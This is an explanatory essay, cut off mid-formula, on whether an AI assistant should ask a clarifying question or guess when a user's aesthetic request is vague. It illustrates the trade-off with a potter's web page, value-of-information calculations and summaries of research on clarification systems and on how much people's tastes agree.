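# When an Assistant Should Ask and When It Should Guess About Vague Aesthetic Preferences

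## The choice an assistant faces when a request leaves taste open

People often ask AI assistants for web pages, pictures and prose in a few words, which usually leave most matters of taste open. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that several different results would satisfy it, though the user may like only some of them. The assistant has to choose colours, typefaces, tone and much else, either by guessing or by asking the user first. Researchers in human–computer interaction have weighed acting against asking since at least the 1990s, mostly for tasks that have a right answer, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document. They have done less work on aesthetic preferences, which are preferences about how something looks, sounds or reads.

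Suppose a potter asks an assistant for a studio web page that is "clean but warm". One page that fits has a cream background, a thin typeface, wide margins, hardly any text and a single photograph of a bowl in morning light. The cream and the daylight make it warm. Another has a dark brown background, headings in a heavy serif typeface and a full-width close-up of rough, unglazed clay. It is also clean, because it has one column and only a few links. Both pages could have the same text and booking form. The potter may love one and dislike the other, or be happy with either.

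The potter's words rule out clutter and coldness but give the assistant little basis for choosing between the two pages. In a study of how people judge the look of websites, Lavie and Tractinsky (2004) separated a "classical" dimension, for orderly and clear design, from an "expressive" one, for originality and the breaking of conventions. "Clean" mainly describes order, and a page can be orderly in any colour. An experiment at Google Labs produced much the same pair of pages. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes running one request, for a meditation app's home screen, ten times. Five ordinary runs all produced light sage green screens with the same heading typeface. In the other five, the system first drew up three design directions and picked one by weighted random choice, and two of those screens were dark, with sharper corners.

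Human designers also get requests like the potter's. In interviews for *Brief2Design* (2026), a study of tools for graphic design, some professionals described clients who supplied detailed specifications or rough drafts, and others described clients who gave only the general context and the audience. Better instructions to users would not fully solve this problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, advises users of its Claude Design tool to state the goal, layout, content and audience. A potter could follow that advice and still not say whether the page should be pale or dark.

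### Four responses

The assistant can build the page on its best guess at the potter's taste. Many website builders that work from plain-language descriptions do this. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) explains that each request to such a tool returns one finished design, with no alternatives to compare, and that defaults settle whatever the user left unstated. A default is the style an assistant produces when nothing in the request or the user's record points elsewhere. The potter does no work beforehand, but afterwards has to look over the finished page, notice what is wrong with it and find words for a correction. A potter who has never seen the dark page may not notice that anything is missing.

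The assistant can also guess and state its assumption. It delivers the pale page and adds that it took "warm" to mean soft and light, and that it can make a darker, earthier version instead. The potter reads one more sentence and learns which choice to reverse. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), a study of language models that turn written engineering briefs into specifications for load-bearing parts, used a stricter version of this approach. One set of instructions told the model to ask nothing and, where the brief left something out, to "choose a reasonable value and state it". Another told it to label every item in the specification as stated in the brief, derived from the brief's numbers, or assumed. Labeling every item is practical for a part with a short list of loads, supports and materials. But a web page contains hundreds of small visual choices,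 and nobody would read a list of them all, so the assistant has to judge which one or two assumptions to mention.

A clarifying question delays the page and requires the potter to form an opinion and put it into words before seeing a draft rather than after. The effort depends on the question. "What style do you have in mind?" leaves the potter to describe the style, while "pale and airy, or dark and earthy?" takes one word to answer. In the engineering study, when the model was allowed to ask, it had to offer two to four concrete interpretations of the unclear point, and it could not ask about anything the brief already stated.

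The assistant can instead show examples, such as two rough versions of the page, and let the potter choose one. The potter doesn't need to know design terms, but has to wait while the assistant makes the versions and then study them. The examples also limit what the assistant can learn. If both drafts are pale, the potter's choice won't show whether they would prefer a dark page. Users sometimes supply the example themselves, and Anthropic's help page suggests attaching an existing document whose style the user wants to replicate.

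An assistant can easily combine these responses. It can send the potter a pale page and ask about colour in the same message, so that the potter has something to look at when answering and loses little if the guess was right.

### How taste differs from a fact or a requirement

The potter's page also needs opening hours, which are a fact the potter knows. An assistant should look them up or ask, because inventing them is an error even if they are plausible. The booking form has to work on a phone, which is a requirement anyone can check by trying the form on one.

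An assistant cannot look up whether the page should be pale or dark. *UI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for tools that build apps from text, assumes that aesthetic quality has no single objective ground truth, so it relies on comparisons by expert designers. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even professionals, who tend to agree about readable type and working layouts, disagree about aesthetic direction.

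A question of taste may also have several good answers for the same person. If the potter would be equally happy with either page, asking which one to build takes the potter's time without improving the page. This can't happen with opening hours, because only one set of hours is correct.

The potter may also have no settled view. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, they could state a preference immediately or first request examples or a technical explanation. Everyone requested examples or an explanation at least once. The group was small and sweaters have practical features as well as attractive ones, but the result probably carries over to web pages, which most people choose less often than clothes. The paper concludes that people partly construct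 their preferences during the exchange. A potter who has to choose between pale and dark before seeing either may be guessing too.

Mistakes of taste are usually reversible, which favours guessing. The assistant can redraw the page in minutes, and a wrong first version hurts nobody. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that estimates whether a question is worth asking. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often inferred that asking first was no better than answering and being corrected. Their test used ambiguous factual questions, but the reasoning depends only on how easy a correction is, so it should also hold for a web page. It no longer holds once the design goes to print. If the potter is about to print two thousand leaflets in the same style, a wrong guess about colour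 costs money.

In practice, the categories overlap. Part of what looks like the potter's taste may be a fact, such as the logo and packaging colours the studio already uses. The potter can easily answer "Do you have a logo?" because it doesn't require an opinion about design. A preference can also become a requirement. Once the potter has said "no serif typefaces", anyone can check the page against that rule, and the assistant can no longer excuse a serif heading as a guess.

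### Belief, evidence and utility

Most research on asking and guessing uses a few ideas from probability and decision theory. Probability here means a degree of belief. If the assistant assigns a 70% probability to the potter preferring the pale page and 30% to the dark one, the figures describe the assistant's uncertainty, even though the potter may already know which they prefer.

An answer changes these beliefs according to how much better it fits one possibility than the other. Suppose the assistant asks what the pots look like, and the potter replies that they are mostly black and rough. Suppose also that 60% of potters who want a dark page would give that reply, but only 20% of those who want a pale one. Using Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies each starting belief by the matching figure, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for dark and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for pale. It then divides each result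 by their total, 0.32, so the probability of dark rises from 30% to about 56%. Indirect evidence about taste typically shifts beliefs in this way without settling the matter. Nobody can list every page a potter might want, so the assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built keeps a short list of written hypotheses about the user's intent. A language model scores how well each one fits the conversation, and the list changes as the user says more.

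Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. On a scale from 0 to 1, the page the potter likes better might score 1 and the other 0.4, since it would still do the job. Two pages the potter likes equally would have the same utility. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks each outcome is. Before the reply about the pots, the pale page has an expected utility of 0.82 and the dark page 0.58. Afterwards the figures are about 0.66 and 0.74, so the dark page becomes the better guess. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much the assistant can expect the answer to improve the result by changing its guess, compared with the trouble of answering.

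### From calendar software to language models

Decision-theoretic treatments of this choice predate language models. In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out twelve principles for software in which the program and the user can both take the initiative. Interface researchers were then arguing over whether to build automated agents or better tools for users to operate directly, and Horvitz wanted to combine them. Several of the principles bear on the potter's page. A system should consider its uncertainty about the user's goals and use dialogue to resolve the key uncertainties, while taking into account the burden of bothering the user needlessly. It should limit the harm from poor guesses and let the user refine the result. When it is uncertain, it should prefer doing less and getting it right over attempting more.

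Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, using a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If it could not identify a day, it opened a view of the likely week and left the rest to the user. An assistant does something similar when it sends the potter a plain layout before committing to a colour scheme. LookOut's problem was easier in one respect, because its main uncertainty was whether the user wanted to schedule something, and the user's next few clicks usually showed whether it had guessed right.

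Twenty years later, research on conversational search began to study clarifying questions as a separate task. In *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues (2019) noted that two people can type the same query, "dinosaur", and need different documents. They divided 198 search topics into 762 more specific needs and paid crowd workers to write more than 10,000 pairs of questions and answers. To see how much one question could help, they had a program pick the best question after seeing the answers. The share of searches whose top result was relevant rose from about 19% to about 50%. When a model had to choose questions without seeing the answers, the share rose from about 18% to about 27%. The model's questions improved results for 45% of the needs and worsened them for 19%, partly because the search program made poor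 use of some answers.

These figures show that a good question can help a great deal and that an ordinary one can do harm. A question about taste would probably achieve less, because each searcher in the dataset had a definite need, written down in advance, and human assessors had already marked which documents met it.

Language models made it possible to ask about vaguer preferences in ordinary conversation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their judgments on new cases. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented examples for others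 to judge. The remaining participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead. The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in most comparisons, and participants generally found them no more demanding than writing.

None of the three domains was visual. Choosing articles comes closest to taste, and the interviews worked well there. The clearest sign that people's descriptions of their own preferences can mislead came from the email domain, where one participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. People can misstate even a rule about email addresses, so a potter's account of "warm" deserves at least as much caution.

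Li and colleagues only instructed their model to ask good questions. More recent work trains models to do so by reward: a language model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to requests for images. The researchers hid between one and 15 details from detailed descriptions of photographs. A small language model, acting as the assistant, then questioned a second model, which played the user and could see the full description. The assistant held 32 conversations about each description. Each conversation's score was the share of hidden details the assistant recovered, and training favoured conversations that scored above the average for that description. The method needs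 a complete description of the wanted image before the first question, which a potter who asks for "clean but warm" has usually not written.

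## How to weigh a question against a guess

An assistant should ask when the improvement it expects from the answer outweighs the trouble of asking. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information, and they worked out how to calculate it in the 1960s. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) covers the case of someone who can run an experiment before making a decision, and Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966.

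People may follow a similar rule without calculating anything. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask a clarifying question when even the best action they can choose now could turn out much worse than what they could do with full information. For example, a waiter asks how a customer wants a steak cooked, but not which fork the customer prefers.

### The rule

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the calculation out for a language model that has to choose between asking and acting. Let θ (theta) stand for what the potter wants, which the assistant cannot see, and let b(θ) be the probability the assistant gives to each possibility. Let a stand for a page the assistant could deliver, and U(θ, a) for the utility of that page to a potter who wants θ. The expected utility of a page is then:

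EU(a) = Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a), summed over every θ

If an assistant has to act now, it delivers the page with the highest expected utility. That utility, V(b), depends on the assistant's beliefs b.

Suppose the assistant could first ask a question q. Each possible answer y has a probability p(y), which follows from the assistant's current beliefs, and each answer would change those beliefs from b to a new set, b′. The assistant would then choose the best page again, this time worth V(b′). The value of information is the average of V(b′) over the possible answers, minus what the assistant could achieve without asking:

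VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b′) − V(b), summed over every y

If c(q) is the burden of asking question q, the question is worth asking when VoI(q) is greater than c(q). An assistant with several candidate questions asks the one with the largest VoI(q) − c(q), updates its beliefs from the answer and repeats the calculation. It delivers the page once no remaining question is worth asking.

The value of information, before subtracting the drawbacks of asking, is never negative, because an assistant can always ignore the answer and deliver the page it would have delivered anyway. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for an assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, predicts answers correctly and picks the best of a fixed set of results. Real systems can fail to meet those conditions, as the search program that Aliannejadi and colleagues used sometimes did. An assistant gains nothing by asking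 if it builds the same page whatever the potter replies.

The term c(q), which covers the potter's time and effort, can change during a task. A fifth question about typefaces probably annoys the potter more than the first. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats a question in the middle of a long task as the same problem, but also counts the interruption. Dong and colleagues use the same value for every question, which they describe as a simplification, since nobody has a good general model of mental effort.

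### The potter's page in numbers

The arithmetic is easier with losses than with utilities. Suppose the page the potter wants has a loss of 0, and the other page has a loss of 1 if the potter ends up keeping it. The figures that follow are illustrative, although researchers have measured some of the real losses from asking questions.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the potter prefers the pale page. If it delivers the wrong page, there is a 70% chance that the potter asks for a correction, which fixes the problem but carries a loss of 0.3 in time and trouble. Otherwise the potter keeps the wrong page, which is a loss of 1. The average loss from delivering the wrong page is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51. The best guess is the pale page, which is wrong 40% of the time, so the expected loss from guessing is 0.4 × 0.51 = 0.204.

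If the potter's answer always identified the right page, asking would remove this loss. The value of information would be 0.204, and the assistant should ask if the question itself causes a smaller loss than that.

Answers about taste are often less reliable. The potter may say "airy" and then dislike the airy page. If an answer identifies the right page only 75% of the time, an assistant that follows it still delivers the wrong page 25% of the time, for an average loss of 0.25 × 0.51 = 0.1275. The value of the question falls to 0.204 − 0.1275 = 0.0765. This drop in reliability removes more than 60% of the question's value because an answer helps only to the extent that it is more reliable than the guess, which was already right 60% of the time.

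If the assistant were already 80% sure that the potter wanted the pale page, it would have no reason to ask the same question, because it should build that page whatever the potter said. Even after the reply "dark and earthy", pale would still be more likely, at about 57%.

The assistant could also make both pages and let the potter choose. Suppose this costs 0.10 and identifies the right page 95% of the time, while a question in words costs 0.05 and has the 75% reliability used above. The table gives the total expected cost of each approach, including any later correction, and changes one part of the example at a time.

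| Situation | Guess | Ask in words | Show both pages | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.204 | 0.178 | 0.126 | Show both |
| The potter can describe the page reliably (95%) | 0.204 | 0.076 | 0.126 | Ask |
| The assistant is 90% sure of the pale page | 0.051 | 0.101 | 0.126 | Guess |
| A correction costs 0.05 and 95% of mismatched users make one | 0.039 | 0.074 | 0.105 | Guess |
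| Printed leaflets: a mismatch costs 5 and nobody can correct it | 2.000 | 1.300 | 0.350 | Show both |

The assistant should guess when it has good evidence or the potter can easily fix a mistake, and ask in words when the potter has a settled view and can express it. The case for showing both pages depends on the gap between 75% and 95%, which is an assumption, and the gap matters most when a mistake is expensive. Nearly any amount of checking is worthwhile before the leaflets go to the printer.

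The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the benefit of stating an assumption. Suppose one extra sentence about the darker alternative raises the share of mismatched potters who ask for a correction from 70% to 90%. The average loss from a mismatch then falls from 0.51 to 0.37, and the expected loss from guessing falls from 0.204 to 0.148. That is a reduction of 0.056 for a sentence that takes a few seconds to read. The reduction would be larger if the sentence also made the correction easier to put into words.

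If half of all potters would be equally happy with either page, the loss from guessing would be 0.102, so even a perfectly reliable answer would be worth only that much. The assistant would be as uncertain about the potter's reply as before, but it would have less reason to ask.

### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. This measure counts the reduction even if the answer would not change the result. In 1956, Dennis Lindley proposed a measure of this kind for choosing experiments. Researchers usually measure the uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Entropy is one bit when two possibilities are equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain.

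This measure can favour useless questions. The assistant's 60–40 uncertainty about the pale and dark pages is about 0.97 bits. Suppose it also has no idea whether the potter prefers hand-drawn or satellite maps, and the page will contain no map. That uncertainty is a full bit, so an assistant that maximises information gain would ask about maps first, even though the answer would not change the page.

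Pranav and colleagues give a less artificial example, a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Either answer would remove some uncertainty, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. Value of information accounts for this difference through the utility U(θ, a), which information gain leaves out.

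In a guessing game where only the exact answer scores a point, less uncertainty usually means a better result, so information gain is a reasonably good measure of a question's value. Design requests are different because a result can be partly right. If two hypotheses about the potter's taste would lead to nearly the same page, the assistant has little reason to find out which is true.

### Questions that only pay off together

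The calculation above looks one question ahead. It compares acting now with acting after a single answer, and it can miss questions whose only use is to prepare for later ones. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives an example with seven outcomes and seven decisions. (The initials stand for "partially observable Markov decision process", a mathematical model of choosing step by step without seeing the full situation.)

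Six of the seven outcomes form a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes in the ring, which have a utility of about 0.95 each, and gets only about 0.05 from each of the other four. The system doesn't know which pair the user loves. The seventh outcome is safe, with a utility of about 0.75 for every user. Six of the seven decisions each produce one of two neighbouring outcomes at random, and the seventh guarantees the safe outcome.

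With no information, a risky decision has an expected utility of 0.35, so the safe decision, at 0.75, is best. If the system asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it, two pairs remain possible. The best risky decision then gives 0.95 if it matches the right pair and 0.5 if it matches the neighbouring one, for an average of 0.725. The system would still take the safe decision, so the question had no value. After a "no", the risky decisions fall even further below 0.75. The same is true of every first question, so a system that looks one step ahead asks nothing.

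Two or three well-chosen questions, however, identify the pair and raise the result to 0.95. Boutilier deducted 0.02 for each question, so even three questions would take only 0.06 off an improvement of 0.20, leaving aside the small rate of wrong answers in his example.

Something similar could happen with the potter's page. A white page with grey text and a standard typeface is a safe choice that few people hate. After one answer, such as "earthy", there may still be too many ways to get the page wrong, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead would keep delivering the white page. A more distinctive page would become the better bet only after further answers about colour, type and photographs. Looking only one question ahead may matter more for taste than for simple facts, because a style consists of many choices that have to fit together.

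Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because the number of possible conversations multiplies with each question. Boutilier's method did most of the computation beforehand and then chose each question in a fraction of a second, but its approximations were so rough that it sometimes looped or asked nonsensical questions. Pranav and colleagues avoid explicit planning by scoring whole conversations during training, so a question that only leads to a better one can still get some of the credit for the final result.

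### An assistant that simulates the answer

The potter example has two pages and a few known probabilities. A language model has to estimate all of these itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that does this, called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning).

REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. The user and the assistant share one reward, but only the user knows the intent that determines it. In the version for conversations, the reward is the value of the final result to the user, minus penalties for the questions the user reads, the answers they write and the wrong results they receive. The assistant therefore gains from a question only if the user does. The user can also respond with a correction, so the assistant can take that possibility into account before deciding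 whether to ask.

REVOIR starts with its list of hypotheses about the user's intent, which had five entries in the tests on factual questions. A language model rates each hypothesis from 0 to 10, and REVOIR scales the ratings into weights that add up to 1. If the only two hypotheses were "a pale, airy page", rated 9, and "a dark, earthy page", rated 6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

It then drafts five candidate questions and estimates the value of asking each one. For each question, it simulates how a user with each hypothesised intent would reply. After each simulated reply, it updates the weights, drafts the response it would then give, and scores that response against the hypotheses. The question's value is the average score minus a penalty for the messages.

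To estimate the value of responding without asking, REVOIR drafts a response and scores it in the same way. If the user can correct mistakes, it also predicts each hypothetical user's correction and estimates how good a second attempt would be. It sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the largest weight, or 0.4 for the potter. REVOIR asks its best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise responds. It repeats the process after the user's next message.

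The estimate of how often people correct mistakes is optimistic for matters of taste, because it implies that nearly every user with a mismatched result will object. In the potter example, only 70% did. If the assistant assumed that all of them would, it would put the average loss from a mismatch at 0.3 and the expected loss from guessing at 0.12. It would then reject a perfectly reliable question that carries a loss of 0.15, although asking would prevent an expected loss of 0.204.

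### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. For example, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. One language model played a user who knew the intended meaning, and another scored each final answer from 0 to 1.

With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR scored up to 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions. A version that maximised information gain was only slightly less accurate, staying just under 0.54, but asked up to nine questions. Answering immediately scored 0.49, and an assistant that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.62. REVOIR therefore achieved nearly half of the improvement that asking could bring.

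In a second version of the test, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. With the most generous limits on message length, REVOIR averaged 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, down from 5.6 questions in the first version, and its score rose slightly to 0.56. With the tightest limits, it asked half as many questions as in the first version, but questions and corrections together rose from 1.9 to 2.2. The information-gain version could score slightly higher, 0.58 against REVOIR's best of 0.57, but it needed almost twice as many questions and corrections to do so.

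Increasing the amount of general reasoning did not produce the same behaviour. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4-mini the standard ReAct instructions, which have a model write down its reasoning before each action, and varied how much reasoning it could do. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that these models use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to the question as they interpret it, without checking that interpretation.

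When it asked no questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to give long answers that covered several meanings at once, such as a list of the actors who had played Santa in four versions of the film. With some reasoning switched on, these answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. Covering several meanings in a factual answer is like showing the potter both pages, but comparing two web pages takes longer than skipping three unwanted names.

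The simulated users limit what we can conclude from these results. Each one started with a definite intent, answered questions from a written description of it, and recognised whether the response matched. When the researchers made the user dismissive 20% of the time, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", REVOIR kept its advantage in accuracy when its first answer was final. The researchers also asked nine people to judge finished conversations. These people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they were satisfied with 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected. If potters are similarly easy to please, an assistant trained or tuned on simulated users will overestimate how much its questions help.

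### Results on household preferences

The second test, ADAPT, is closer to measuring taste. An assistant plans breakfast in a text simulation of a house for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies.

REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences after about two questions. A model other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions in this setting satisfied about 44% after nearly ten. An assistant told to keep asking reached about 52% after 22 questions, and one that never asked reached about 28%. Even an assistant that could see every preference satisfied only 65.5%, since it still had to carry out the plan correctly.

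Part of REVOIR's lead came from the example preference profiles in its instructions. The 59% figure is for users whose own profiles were among those examples, and the 56% figure is for new users. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, still ahead of the fine-tuned model and level with the assistant that asked 22 questions. Knowing what other people tend to like therefore accounted for about half of REVOIR's lead over the fine-tuned model.

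REVOIR also satisfied more preferences when it kept a separate probability for each one. It satisfied about 50% that way, compared with 33% to 36% when it had no examples and tracked whole sets of preferences. Separate probabilities may work better for breakfast preferences than for design preferences. Someone who wants oat milk and wants drinks first will be happy with both, but a potter who likes dark backgrounds and thin typefaces may dislike them together, because thin letters are hard to read on a dark page.

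The researchers set a penalty of only 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, but REVOIR stopped asking after about two questions, some way short of the 65.5% possible with full knowledge. Further questions might have added little. REVOIR may also have stopped too soon because it looks only one question ahead, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Neither test involved real users, and anyone can check most of the breakfast preferences, so they are easier to ask about than "warm".

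### Confidence thresholds

Simulating several answers to several questions takes many calls to a language model. A rule that needs fewer calls is to ask whenever the model's confidence in its best guess falls below a fixed level, such as 90%.

If answers are perfectly reliable, a question is worth asking when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the loss from a mismatch, exceeds the loss from asking. In the potter example, the loss is 0.05 for a question and 0.51 for a mismatch, so the assistant should ask when it is less than about 90% sure. For the leaflets, where the loss from a mismatch is 5, it should ask when it is less than 99% sure. If corrections are as easy and common as in the fourth row of the table, it should never ask, because even a 50% chance of a mismatch carries a slightly smaller expected loss than the question. No single confidence threshold suits all these cases.

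Dong and colleagues found this when they compared their value-of-information method with confidence thresholds and other rules on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each task and penalty per question. In one set of tests, the best confidence threshold was 90% when questions carried almost no penalty and 50% when each carried a penalty of 0.10. Telling a model to ask when it was unsure did worse than either their method or a confidence threshold.

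The value-of-information method did badly when each question carried a penalty of 0.20. It scored −0.96, while the best policy, asking nothing, scored 0. A correct calculation would have led the model to ask nothing, so the model had probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The method depends on the model's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals. If a model wrongly assigns a 90% probability to everyone liking cream backgrounds, it will do the calculation correctly and still fail to ask.

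Nguyen-Hien and colleagues met the same difficulty when they had an assistant ask questions until its certainty reached a set level. For Llama-3.1-70B, that level, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 when the first answer was final and 0.85 when users could correct it. A company could set separate thresholds for web pages, logos and print, but it would have to revise them whenever it changed the model or a mistake became more or less serious.

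### Whether the answer would change the result

Another shortcut is to check whether different answers to a question would lead to different results. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to programming requests. Its system first collects possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each. It discards questions that are unrelated to how the program should behave or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on the first answer and three based on the second, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs in a group produce it. The system keeps the question only if the two groups have different stable outputs for at least one input.

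Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 programming tasks with missing details and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per task. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the system's questions that were needed with the share of needed questions that it asked. Averaged over four language models, CONTRA scored 41% and the best rival 27%. With one of the models, removing the comparison of programs lowered the share of the system's questions that were needed from 36% to 28%, but the system asked slightly more of the needed questions, so the comparison mainly prevented useless ones.

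The same idea could help with the potter's page. Before asking whether "warm" means soft or earthy, the assistant could draft a page for each answer. If both came out as the same sage green screen, the potter's answer would make no difference and there would be no need to ask. Like CONTRA, the assistant would need several drafts per answer, because two pages from identical instructions can differ by chance. Another system in the programming tests compared programs written from the same request without supplying different answers, and only about 17% of its questions were needed.

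Comparing pages is harder than comparing program outputs, because almost any two pages differ somewhere and no test on shared inputs can show which differences matter. Even a large difference doesn't make a question worthwhile if the potter would be happy with both pages. CONTRA's test can rule out a question, but if a question passes, the assistant still has to estimate how much the potter would mind getting the wrong page before deciding whether to ask it.

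## How well a person's taste can be predicted

The potter example used a 60% chance that the potter prefers the pale page, a figure that an assistant would have to estimate. For a new user, it can only go by what other people like. For a returning user, it may also have past choices, edits and remembered remarks. Researchers have tested both kinds of prediction on designs and pictures, and both beat chance by less than one might hope.

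### Shared and private taste

Psychologists measure how much taste people share by having a group rate the same things, such as faces, twice. If nearly everyone rates one face above another, the difference reflects shared taste. If one person rates a face higher than the others do both times, that reflects private taste. Ratings that change between rounds show inconsistency, which a single round can't separate from private taste.

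Johannes Hönekopp applied this method to faces in 2006. Earlier studies had used average ratings, which made attractiveness look like something most people agree on. According to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Hönekopp found that only about half of the stable variation in ratings was shared, and that the proportion depended considerably on how varied the faces were. The voice study itself found that tastes in voices differ widely on every measure of agreement the researchers used.

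*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used Hönekopp's method to compare taste in faces with taste in abstract art. Ninety-five women rated 100 faces for attractiveness and 100 artworks for liking. Private taste made up 40% of taste in faces and 75% of taste in the artworks. The researchers told half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate as other people would. This changed the face ratings more than the art ratings, perhaps because people have a clearer idea of what others like in a face.

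Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* that people largely agreed about faces and natural landscapes but differed more about paintings and architecture. When people repeated their judgments, they were about equally consistent for all four, so the disagreement about buildings doesn't come from more erratic judgments. In announcing the study, the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) suggested that the features of art and architecture have no clear relevance for most people, which may keep tastes from converging.

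An average can be very precise and still describe individuals poorly. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports an experiment in which participants rated the beauty of photographs. When researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves, the halves' average ratings had a correlation of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The ratings of two individual participants had an average correlation of only 0.40. A company with enough data could therefore know the average user's taste almost exactly and still often be wrong about a particular user.

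None of these experiments used web pages. Web pages are made by people, so the variation in taste is probably closer to that for buildings than for landscapes. But people also have to use web pages, which should bring opinions somewhat closer together.

### How far designers agree

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) measured how much designers agreed about mobile app screens, which are similar to the potter's page. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce four versions of a screen from each of 100 descriptions, which gave six pairs per description and 600 in all. Twenty designers judged every pair and had to mark one screen as "better" or "much better" than the other, with no option to call a tie.

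On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The designers disagreed 37.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so alpha was 1 − 37.6/50, or about 0.25.

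Agreement varied with the type of screen. It was 72% for forms and between 66% and 68% for lists, phone diallers and search pages, but only 54% to 57% for login screens, media players, camera screens and pages of legal terms. Forms may have produced more agreement because they have a definite purpose and some versions visibly serve it better. Login screens have a definite purpose too, but perhaps they all worked well enough that only their style was left to judge.

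In about three quarters of the judgments, the designer chose "better" rather than "much better". Types of screen that produced more agreement also produced more "much better" judgments.

To find out what the designers disagreed about, the researchers returned to the 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Thirteen designers explained their choices in writing, and GPT-5 grouped the explanations by theme. Some wanted calm screens with few options, while others wanted more information in view. Some found light, neutral colours legible and trustworthy, while others thought dark or saturated ones looked more expensive. They also disagreed about large photographs and illustrations, and about whether a screen should emphasize one main button or show more of its features.

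The potter's two pages differ in both colour and imagery, so a group like this could easily split over them. The word "clean" would not help much, because clean layout and readability was the most common theme in the designers' explanations, and two designers who disagreed could both have asked for it.

The raters' level of expertise is somewhat unclear. Peng and colleagues describe them as professional designers with at least a year of experience. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, reports a dataset with the same size and agreement figures, but describes the raters as ranging from students who had taken one introductory course to people with design jobs. Agreement among ordinary users could be higher or lower.

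### What a majority-pleasing default can achieve

Suppose an assistant always delivers the screen that most designers prefer. The agreement figure limits how many people this default can suit. Let m be the share of designers who prefer the majority's choice. Two designers picked at random agree if both are in the majority, which has probability m², or if both are in the minority, which has probability (1 − m)². This gives:

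agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

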